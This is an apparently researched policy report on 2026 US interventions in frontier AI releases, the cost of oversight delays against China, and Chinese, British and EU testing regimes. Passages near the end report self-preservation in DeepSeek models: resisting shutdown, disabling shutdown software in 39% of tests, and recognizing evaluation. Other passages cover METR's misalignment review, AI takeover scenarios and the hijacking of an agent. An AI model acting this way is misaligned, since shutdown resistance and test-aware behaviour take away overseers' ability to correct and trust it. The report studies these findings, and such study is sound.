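Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale has four criteria: how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily someone could discover the jailbreak. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's method would score low on the first criterion. An agreed scale would have given Anthropic and the government a way to argue about the evidence in June, before either made the dispute public.

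### Who lost access

Most customers had used Fable 5 for only three days and could go back to an older model, so many of them probably lost little. Businesses that had built it into their software had more work. Greenberg Traurig advised them to look for any program that called the models automatically and to check whether foreign employees or contractors could access the models.

Allies had more to lose because Project Glasswing had grown by June to roughly 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, according to Defense One (2026). The June 26 exemption restored Mythos 5 only to selected U.S. organizations and their foreign employees. Axios reported that the loss had "stunted" allies' cyber capabilities. According to an official cited by Defense One, the NSA's own red teams could no longer use Mythos either, because their permission came through Glasswing. The timing suggests that the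 national security order caused the NSA's loss of access.

There is no evidence that a Chinese developer caught up because of the suspension. It lasted nineteen days, about a tenth of a six-month lead, and Anthropic could keep working on its next model, though perhaps more slowly if foreign staff couldn't use the latest one. Chinese companies also couldn't copy Fable 5 by training on its answers while it was unavailable. The suspension may do more lasting harm to American sales, because foreign customers now know that the U.S. government can cut them off overnight, which makes a Chinese model they can download look more dependable.

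### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on June 26, the day Lutnick partly relaxed the controls on Mythos 5. The company gave GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners at first. The national cyber director's office and the White House's science policy office had asked for the limit. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model's launch in advance.

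The White House did this by request, without a legal order. Fortune (2026), contrasting the two companies' situations, noted that OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary. Officials were still designing the voluntary release review under Executive Order 14409. OpenAI had recently seen what Commerce could do to a company that resisted, though an Axios source said OpenAI had been working with the White House on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline.

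It is unclear how much control officials had over which customers got access. OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government which partners were taking part. But Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees the government was approving access "customer by customer". Approval of that kind is close to licensing, even if the companies and officials call it something else.

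Altman hoped the restriction would last a couple of weeks, and OpenAI promised general release "in the coming weeks". Neither gave a date or said what test would end the restriction. Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model, which could take a long time if agencies disagreed. The Information reported that Altman still considered the limited release the best way to get the model to the public quickly.

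This approach suited the danger better than the Anthropic order did. It came before the public launch, so ordinary customers didn't lose a tool they relied on. It also kept the model from unknown users of any nationality while the vetted partners tried it. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities.

However, the limit covered three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI described Terra as about as good as GPT-5.5 at half the price, and GPT-5.5 was already public. Unless Terra was unusually good at hacking, there was little reason to hold it back, although OpenAI may have preferred to release all three together.

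A short delay like this reduces the measured American lead, but it doesn't necessarily change what OpenAI can build. Vetting customers also makes it harder for competitors to copy the model. The delay probably hurt customers most, including foreign ones who now needed American officials' approval.

### The pause in cryptography research

Encryption depends on mathematical problems that are too hard for an attacker to solve in practice. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that since the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work.

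The New York Times reported on December 3 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. The NSA had made the request weeks earlier, according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. Neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied the request by December 4.

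Reports disagree about whether the companies complied. Citing Reuters, *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Anthropic had been on hold since October, Google had almost stopped in November, and OpenAI had also paused. VandeHei found it unclear whether all the companies had paused. In Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), AFP wrote that the companies appeared to confirm that they were still running tests.

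AFP based its reading on the joint statement of December 5, published by Anthropic (2026). The companies argued in it that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That is an argument against long pauses, but the statement doesn't show whether the companies had paused. Reuters was more specific, giving dates for two companies, but it relied on unnamed sources.

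The companies confirmed that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had reported these to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose. They wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were strengthening safeguards so that their models wouldn't help develop new attacks. They did not name the affected algorithms, describe their methods, or mention the NSA's request.

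A pause makes some sense if the danger is theft, because China can't steal an attack that nobody has worked out. But the weaknesses are in the mathematics, so a rival could discover them independently. A pause can therefore only give people more time to change their encryption. On December 2 the NSA publicly urged them to do so faster. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish changing their own systems in the first half of 2027, and many organizations will probably take longer. If Chinese models are about six months behind in this kind of mathematics too, there may be barely enough time.

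The secrecy itself did harm. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, reported that mixed messages from government and industry left even cybersecurity experts unsure how serious the threat was, while Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged. At least one ally seems to have known enough to judge the finding. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called it new and valid, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*.

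The NSA is considering tighter rules for sensitive code-breaking research at AI companies, Reuters reported. Researchers would need security clearances, which usually go only to U.S. citizens, and the NSA would see significant findings first. Because the agency also spies on foreign communications, it could be tempted to use a weakness before telling others to fix it. There is no evidence that it plans to, but the conflict of interest is a good reason to involve another body in the decision.

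President Trump's stated reason for rejecting a voluntary review in May was fear that China would overtake American companies if they slowed down. By the fall, fear of China had become a reason to stop American research, because the worry was now that China would steal from American companies that were moving faster.

### Speed without a published rule

The best defense of these interventions is that a dangerous model can do harm long before Congress passes a law. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by the export-control lawyer Loveless, sets out the case for stopping foreign access first and settling the technical argument later. On that view, officials were right to use export controls because they were fast and already in law. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally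 reviewed the Anthropic order and that the law did not require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported. Skipping that review made the order quicker, but it also removed a chance for someone to ask whether a ban based on nationality would fix a faulty safeguard.

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but objects to the lack of a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Lutnick's letter let the company apply for a license, but without published criteria Anthropic couldn't know how to qualify for one or how to show that a refusal was wrong. Rozenshtein calls the letter "standardless". He adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, already in a legal fight with Anthropic, celebrated the order. Published criteria would have made it easier to tell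 whether the order was motivated by safety concerns or by hostility toward the company.

When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Four weeks earlier, Trump had signed an order that expressly did not create a mandatory license.

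These three cases may not be the only ones. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models and that the NSA examines unreleased ones more closely than the public knows. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he thinks the government's recent caution is sensible. Outsiders would need to know which models the government held back, and why, to check whether that caution was justified and whether officials treated competing companies alike.

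## How much time does oversight take, and what does delay cost?

A 30-day review uses up about 8% of a 12-month lead if all development stops during it, and almost none if development continues. How much of the lead a review uses up therefore depends on what it delays as well as how long it takes.

### Release, internal use and training

A developer can delay a model's release, its own use of the model, or the training that produces it. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary from Tech Trenches, reports that Anthropic was doing all three by the end of November 2026. It was holding some new models back from general release until its filters against misuse improved. It had decided to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to develop more capable ones. It had also moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January.

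A delay in release reduces a company's sales, but its researchers can keep using the model to build the next one. In October Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. That delay was longer than the 90-day review that President Trump rejected in May. But Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos for at least part of that time, so the delay hurt the company's market position more than its research.

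Making a company wait to use its newest model internally slows development directly, because AI now does some of the work of improving AI and the company loses some of that help while it waits. The testing nonprofit METR studied AI's contribution to research inside Anthropic and published its results in November. It estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that AI's contribution probably explained most of the increase.

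A delay in training postpones the model itself, along with every later test, use and sale of it.

The U.S. release review under Executive Order 14409 formally delays only a model's release, but it may also delay internal use, since the unpublished framework reportedly makes companies limit their own employees' access during the 30 days.

### The arithmetic

The share of a lead that a delay uses up is

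share = f × d / L

where d is the length of the delay, L is the lead, and f is the fraction of development that stops. The table shows the share when everything stops (f = 1) and the rival keeps advancing at its usual speed.

| Delay | Share of a 12-month lead | Share of a 6-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 4% | 8% |
| 30 days | 8% | 16% |
| 42 days (six weeks) | 12% | 23% |
| 60 days | 16% | 33% |
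| 90 days | 25% | 49% |

Few reviews would stop all of a company's development. If a tenth of it had to wait for a 90-day review, the company would lose nine days, or 5% of a six-month lead. If only the release had to wait, the company would mainly lose revenue, and customers would get the model later. Losing revenue can still slow development eventually, because companies use revenue to buy chips.

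Repeated delays make the difference between pausing work and postponing release much larger. Suppose a company finishes three frontier models a year and stops all work for 30 days each time. It loses 90 days every year, and a six-month lead is gone in about two years. If it keeps working and releases each model 30 days late, the loss never grows beyond 30 days, because the models come out as often as before. That assumes the reviewers can keep up. If they have too few staff and models start to queue, the delay gets longer with each one.

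### Would China keep advancing?

If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers might too, because they learn a lot from American models. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models, now six or seven months behind American ones, would be 13 or 14 months behind if their developers had no American models to follow.

Suppose learning from American models puts Chinese developers six months ahead of where they would otherwise be, and American companies then delay each release by an extra six months. Chinese developers would wait about six months longer for new models to learn from, so the gap between the best available models on each side might hardly change. ChinaTalk concludes that release delays would probably preserve the true American lead and might even widen it.

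This offset depends on how Chinese companies learn from American ones. Copying a model through its answers requires access to the model, so a later release slows the copier, but spies who steal weights or research secrets don't have to wait for a release. If American companies make their models harder to copy, Chinese developers will gain less from each release, so a delay will hurt them less.

Limits on development itself would reduce the American lead more. ChinaTalk expects them to eliminate a good part of it, though probably not all. One reason some would remain is that each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last, so a company that gives up half its computing power loses much less than half its progress. By the Institute for Progress's figures, each halving sets a company back a little over three months.

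The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead at four to eight months. It estimates that in the extreme case, a complete American halt, China would take about a year to catch up because it would have to discover for itself what it now copies. If so, the 12-month column of the table is the better guide, even though the measured gap is about six months. The one-year estimate is the forecasters' untested judgment.

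### Why a six-week delay may cost only two or three days

Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining "substantial", because the top American companies are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Six weeks is about a quarter of a six-month lead over Chinese models and nearly half of a three-month lead over an American competitor. Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if the company was not satisfied with its safety progress by January.

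Forecasters at the AI Futures Project got a far smaller number. In their model of AI progress, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

One training run slipped by six weeks, but that delays dangerous AI by only two to three days, because Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research in the meantime and could keep improving models it had already pretrained. Its competitors didn't stop either. Losing two and a half days out of 42 is equivalent to stopping about 6% of development (f = 0.06), which would use up a little over 1% of a six-month lead.

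That gives people worried about China little reason to object to the delay, but it also means the delay gives the world almost no extra time to prepare. Its value depends on what Anthropic does before January. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. If these measures make the next model harder to steal, the six-week delay will have done more good than two or three extra days of preparation would suggest.

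Outsiders can't check the dates because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when pretraining starts. However, Anthropic had already told investors in its October share prospectus that it was delaying a training run by more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Investors don't seem to have minded the delay. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's announcement, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

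A required wait before internal use could slow AI development far more than Anthropic's training delay, because it would apply to every new model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days.

Waiting for a new model sets research back by less than the length of the wait, because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Suppose the newest model would double the speed of research and the previous one makes it 1.5 times as fast. A 60-day wait would then set research back 15 days, and eight such waits in a row would set it back 120 days. These speeds are invented to illustrate how short delays can add up to more than the length of a single wait.

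Gould and Bostock write "only" 126 days because Amodei has said that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and a 60-day wait wouldn't provide that much time. Someone worried about China could see 126 days as a long time, since it is about 70% of a six-month lead.

### Who wants how much delay?

| Proposal | What would have to wait | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Release to trusted partners (voluntary) | Up to 30 days |
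| Institute for Progress | Nothing yet | No set time |
| Anthropic's own rule | Use of a new frontier model to develop better ones | 14 days |
| Amodei's proposed law | The same, at every frontier company | 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency decides |
| AI Futures Project, one of four options | Use of any model in AI research | Until about nine months after its training ends |
| Lifland | AI research and development | While the United States seeks a deal with China |

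President Trump rejects a slowdown because he thinks whoever wins in AI will win everything else. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead. If that is true, losing even a small part of the American lead to delay would be a serious loss. But this argument is strongest against measures that stop development, and Trump has also opposed binding rules that would let it continue.

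After Amodei first called for a slowdown in September, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express responds by citing the economist George Stigler's argument that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit. David Sacks, who still advises Trump, accused Amodei of this by calling his November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported. The plan exempts smaller companies, which a firm trying to keep out new competitors would be unlikely to want. But it could help Anthropic if the other large developers found the rules harder to meet than Anthropic did.

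Some opponents of new rules would rely on lawsuits instead. On ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk*, the hosts discussed Sacks's reply to Amodei and debated whether product liability could replace new rules. They also discussed how much an 18-month pause would set back cures for cancer. Liability punishes careless companies without delaying careful ones, but it applies only after the harm, and no company could pay for a catastrophe whose damages exceed what the company is worth. Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation.

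In July, more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" AI that automates AI development, but they didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that OpenAI supported the letter and said AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Some signers wanted more, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared what was coming to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and called for companies to coordinate and slow down.

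OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the break-in at Hugging Face had forced his company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An accident can therefore cause an unplanned delay of the kind that opponents of oversight want to avoid.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) agrees with the employees that the government should prepare. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan accept that fully automated AI research might be close and dangerous, but they are unsure of both, so they favor steps that would be worth taking even if the danger turns out to be small. IFP's 23 recommendations include ensuring companies can build data centers in the United States and working with China on guidelines for rapid growth in AI's abilities. Fist and Khan hope that good preparation would let AI improve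 faster and spread more widely than it does now. The weakness of this approach is that the government has to recognize when to slow down, and companies see their new models long before officials do.

In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that companies now had to slow down so that work on the risks could keep up. One danger he described was that a group of AI agents slightly more capable than today's could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months.

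Amodei's November plan would require risk assessments when a company starts training a frontier model, starts using it internally, or releases it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release. Evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's. During the 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to develop its next frontier models, except for safety work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Amodei would rather block models that pass certain levels of ability without matching safeguards than cap computing power, but he doesn't say what those levels should be.

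The exemption for safety work could be hard to police. The AI Futures Project thinks most research will mix safety and capability work, and that a regulator will struggle to tell them apart. It suggests requiring companies to publish nearly all the results and code from their safety research. A company that used this research to improve its models would then be sharing the improvements with its competitors.

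Mowshowitz supports much of the plan but doubts that it is strong enough. He argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a determined company could satisfy a requirement for risk reports without being honest about its risks. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised evaluators employee-like access, but he says neither has fully provided it, partly to protect trade secrets.

Amodei wants to combine the slowdown with tighter chip controls. The New Indian Express sees a tension in asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time, but the two goals are numerically compatible. If controls extended the lead from six months to nine, a 90-day halt would use up 33% of it instead of 49%. The difficulty is political, because China is less likely to slow down too if it thinks the purpose is to hold it back.

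The AI Futures Project has worked out stricter domestic rules. One would require companies to spend at least 70% of their computing power serving customers and 25% on published safety research, which leaves 5% for making models more capable. If a company now spends half its computing power on development, the rule would cut that tenfold. By IFP's figures, such a cut would set the United States back about 11 months, nearly all of the one-year lead that the forecasters think it has.

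The forecasters would ideally regulate risk directly. In their example, developing AI at full speed carries a 75% chance that AI permanently takes control from humans, and careful regulation reduces this to about 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. Each of three companies could then take a risk of roughly 1% a month. The forecasters chose these numbers to illustrate the method, and they admit that the limit is enormously high compared with the one in a billion per flight hour that American regulators allow for catastrophic aircraft failures.

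Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, wants AI research paused as soon as possible. He thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead. A pause would show China that the United States was serious about an agreement. If China were determined to race anyway, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

Other proposals call for longer pauses. The group earlier proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes halting dangerous advances until development can proceed safely, while letting people keep using today's safe applications. A bill from Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently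 ban "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

Amodei answers that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also believes companies can build it safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise. His disagreement with Lifland is mostly about how long safety research needs. If it needs one extra year, the United States could perhaps delay for most of that time alone. If it needs ten years, no delay that only American companies observe will be long enough, and the difference between 30 days and 90 hardly matters.

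### What the time buys

Some of the benefits are easy to count. Amodei says Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Government testers found a way to hijack ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI fixed the flaw within one business day. Neither result required a long delay, which suggests that a good test is more useful in its first days than in its last.

Delaying a model's release helps defenders only if they get the model, or its findings, before attackers do, because they need weeks or months to repair flaws and install the updates. A review that keeps the model from everyone, including banks and hospitals, delays its release without giving defenders that head start.

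Public trust is harder to measure. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, large majorities of Republican voters favored government testing. They support oversight in principle, but that doesn't show how many of them would accept a three-month delay, or losing half the lead over China, to get it.

Outside scrutiny can also show why a model appears safe. In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

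This is a strong argument for spending time on oversight. A model that is safe because it is weak becomes less safe as it improves, and METR's November estimate suggests that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. Outsiders relying on Anthropic's conclusion alone would have learned that the risk was low, but not that the main reason for it might soon disappear. METR also saw examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these made the company's monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did.

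METR wasn't confident that the methods it used in the review would have detected a higher risk. It published its assessment of the situation in July on October 20. By then, Anthropic's newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, had been out for four weeks. Anthropic also redacted much of METR's November report. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but said the details could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Evaluators who already work inside a company could begin before a model is finished, which would make their findings more timely and leave less to do in the weeks before release.

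## How do China, the United Kingdom and the European Union test AI under the same pressure?

China makes companies pass a check before they offer an AI service to the public, mostly to control what the service can write. The United Kingdom tests the most powerful American models for dangerous abilities, but only if the developers agree. The European Union makes developers assess severe risks from their own frontier models, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine those that don't.

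| | China | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must take part | Companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public | Nobody, since developers volunteer | Developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties for the most capable |
| When | Before launch, with in-house checks after major updates | Before and after release | Throughout a model's life |
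| What the tests cover | 31 risks, mostly about content | Dangerous abilities, safeguards and unwanted behavior | Severe risks, which the developer assesses |
| Who sees the result | The regulator, while the public sees a list of filed services | The developer and the institute, which publishes some results | The EU AI Office |
| What happens on failure | The company can't legally launch the service | The developer decides what to do | The European Commission can restrict sales or impose a fine |

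### China's check on public services

Since 2023, Chinese rules have required companies to assess the security of any generative AI service with "public opinion properties" or a "capacity for social mobilization", and to file it with the Cyberspace Administration. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) compares these rules with CAISI's testing agreements. Officials in both China and the United States want to see a model early because acting after its release may be too late.

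The Chinese rules apply to services offered to the public. A simple public chatbot has to go through the process, while a far more capable model that a company uses only for its own research does not. The U.S. release review instead selects models by their hacking ability, even if the public will never use them.

Companies had filed 1,245 generative AI services by October 31, 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 apps and features had registered with local offices, which handle products built on a model already on file. Each app must show users the model's name and its filing or registration number. The regulator added 133 filings in September and October, more than two a day. At that rate, officials probably can't examine each service as closely as British testers examine a frontier model.

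A company that skips the process can have its product removed. In 2025 the regulator ran a national campaign against misuse of AI, and unfiled models were among its first targets. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* reports that by June, platforms working under Shanghai's regulator had removed more than 820,000 pieces of illegal content and 2,700 AI agents. The Shanghai regulator also summoned the company behind Zhumengdao, a companion app whose characters had produced vulgar content. Under a revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since early 2026, penalties depend on the harm done, and companies that promptly correct minor violations may avoid punishment, according to Mondaq's *Checking In, Checking Out*.

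### The question banks

China's test standard took effect on November 1, 2025. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, published an English translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The AI developers DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and MiniMax helped draft the standard used to test them.

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "socialist core values", discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, violations of other people's rights, and wrong or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

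To prepare for an assessment, a company must have a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks and update it every month. At least 90% of the model's sampled answers must be free of every risk. According to a summary by Tech Jacks Solutions, the sample is 1,000 questions, so a model can give up to 100 unacceptable answers and still pass.

Another bank holds at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, the assessor asks 300 of these and the model must refuse at least 95%.

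The model should answer another 500 questions, which cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", along with subjects such as gender and health. Developers therefore have to train a model to discuss Chinese politics in an acceptable way, because one that avoids politics altogether would fail. In its notes on a 2024 forerunner of the standard, CSET described the guidelines for such answers as specific to China's tightly censored internet.

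The minimum numbers roughly indicate how much weight political content gets. The "core values" group comes first and opens with incitement to overthrow the socialist system. Each of its eight risks needs at least 50 questions, so the group must make up at least 400 of the 2,000. But it also includes violence, pornography and terrorism, and the nine kinds of discrimination together need at least 450 questions. Companies must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords, with at least 200 for each core-values risk and 100 for each kind of discrimination.

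The omissions matter more for frontier models. None of the 31 risks is specifically about whether a model can hack, help someone make a biological weapon, or escape human control. A 90% pass rate would also be far too low for such dangers, which are much more serious than offensive answers. A chatbot that gives working instructions for a weapon one time in ten has no effective safeguard.

CSET's editors also doubt that China can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, because its AI companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly. The pressure they describe comes from competition inside China, much as American developers are pressured mainly by one another.

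### Severe risks in Chinese policy

Chinese officials have dealt with severe risks mostly through guidance. In September 2025, a standards committee and a cybersecurity center, both under the Cyberspace Administration, published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found that the framework contains much more about catastrophic risks than the first version, from 2024. The framework warns that terrorists might use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and proposes keeping sensitive material on these subjects out of training data.

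The framework also treated loss of control as a serious risk. Its appendix on trustworthy AI listed human control as the first principle, and the framework suggested "circuit breakers" and one-click controls for extreme situations. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called the new emphasis on keeping technology under human control a "major leap", according to China Daily. The framework was much weaker on open-weight models. It warned that criminals could turn them into malicious models, but offered little beyond better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to another.

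The framework isn't binding, but Chinese guidance can become a technical standard quickly. Ten days after publishing version 2.0, the standards committee invited organizations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks. The regulator's binding proposals have stayed closer to everyday use. In December 2025 it published draft rules for AI that imitates human companionship. A company would have to carry out a security assessment when it launched such a service, made major technical changes, or reached one million registered users (Picozza, 2026, *China's Draft Regulations On Human-Like AI*).

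Version 3.0 followed on September 14, 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). It deals at length with AI agents, recommending that each have its own identity and as few permissions as possible, and that a person approve its riskiest actions. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* reports that the framework also discusses models that deceived their evaluators or refused to shut down.

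A Chinese official has admitted that testing lags behind these ambitions. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei of the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology center said that China still needed experts to test regularly for contaminated training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components, and to test how strong safeguards are. Another contributor said the intended system would combine companies' own assessments, outside checks and spot checks by regulators.

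Rivalry with the United States has affected what Chinese officials count as a safety risk. OhmyNews reports that the new framework lists supply chains cut by foreign export controls as a risk inherent in AI. In an article that month, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called AI a new arena for competition between great powers. According to HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*, he listed six dangers, with threats to political security first and cyberattacks second, and named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of what was coming. Fear of American models gives China a reason both to test for hacking ability and to build models that hack equally well.

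China's official counterpart to the British and American institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* described it as a way for China to take part in AI safety governance abroad, and predicted that a new international organization would replace it in that role. CnAISDA has no known part in approving Chinese models, which is the Cyberspace Administration's job.

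### What Chinese developers publish

Until recently, Chinese developers published very little about severe risks. In July 2025, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, published a framework for managing these risks, but few companies reported on their own models. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 15, 2026, which found that developers had published a safety report with only 3.6% of them, or about 31.

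Several Chinese companies took further safety measures in the fall of 2026. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model, including tests by outside evaluators, which no major Chinese AI company had done before. Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that Tencent had also left material on building hacking tools and breaking into systems out of Hy4's cybersecurity training. Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Z.ai released the weights of GLM 5.3 in stages after security reviews. Alibaba kept its most powerful model closed, though it may also have had commercial reasons.

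Limiting what a model learns makes particular sense for an open-weight developer, because teaching a downloaded model a skill it never had takes more work than removing its refusals.

DeepSeek paid Concordia AI to test whether V4 Pro could escape human control, and agreed not to review, change or veto the findings. Concordia found that the model had only a limited ability to copy itself or deceive its makers, but resisted being shut down in some tests. The August version was substantially safer than the April version. Báo Mới's *DeepSeek lo ngại nguy cơ mất kiểm soát mô hình AI* reports Concordia's warning that skilled users could get around the improvements. Because the April version was already public, the study could not replace testing before deployment.

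Fangcun AI, another Beijing group, tested a smaller DeepSeek model in October without funding or special access from the company. When warned that it was about to be shut down, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. This fell to 2% when it was explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. The drop suggests that the model was mostly trying to finish its task and had no general drive to survive. Fangcun also found that the model often seemed to recognize when it was being tested, so it might behave differently in normal use.

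These companies became more open while competing hard with one another and with American developers, which suggests that rivalry doesn't always reduce safety work, though customers and regulators abroad may have given them a commercial reason to look responsible. No binding Chinese rule is known to have required the tests, so the companies could stop at any time.

### Britain's voluntary tests

The United Kingdom renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, four months before the United States renamed its own testing body. Technology Secretary Peter Kyle told the institute to concentrate on serious security risks, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. It would not deal with bias or free speech. He announced the change three days after Britain joined the United States in declining to sign the Paris summit's declaration.

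The AI Security Institute still studies risks other than deliberate misuse. In May 2026 it published a report on whether AI systems will become harder for people to oversee. It also works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and defense science agencies, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.

The institute can't force companies to take part in testing, so it depends on agreements with developers. It signed one with Microsoft on May 5, 2026, the day CAISI announced its own. Anthropic, however, withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute before release. The institute has used the computing power used to train a model as a rough guide to whether it needs testing, and accepts that this could miss other models that pose a risk. After a test, it gives its findings to the developer, which decides what to change.

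Some of the institute's published work is useful to governments that have no access to unreleased models. In 2026 it measured the length of the hacking tasks AI can complete by itself, defining length as the time a human expert would need. In February it estimated that the length of task frontier models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is an almost sixfold increase per year. Three months earlier it had estimated a doubling time of eight months, or a nearly threefold increase per year.

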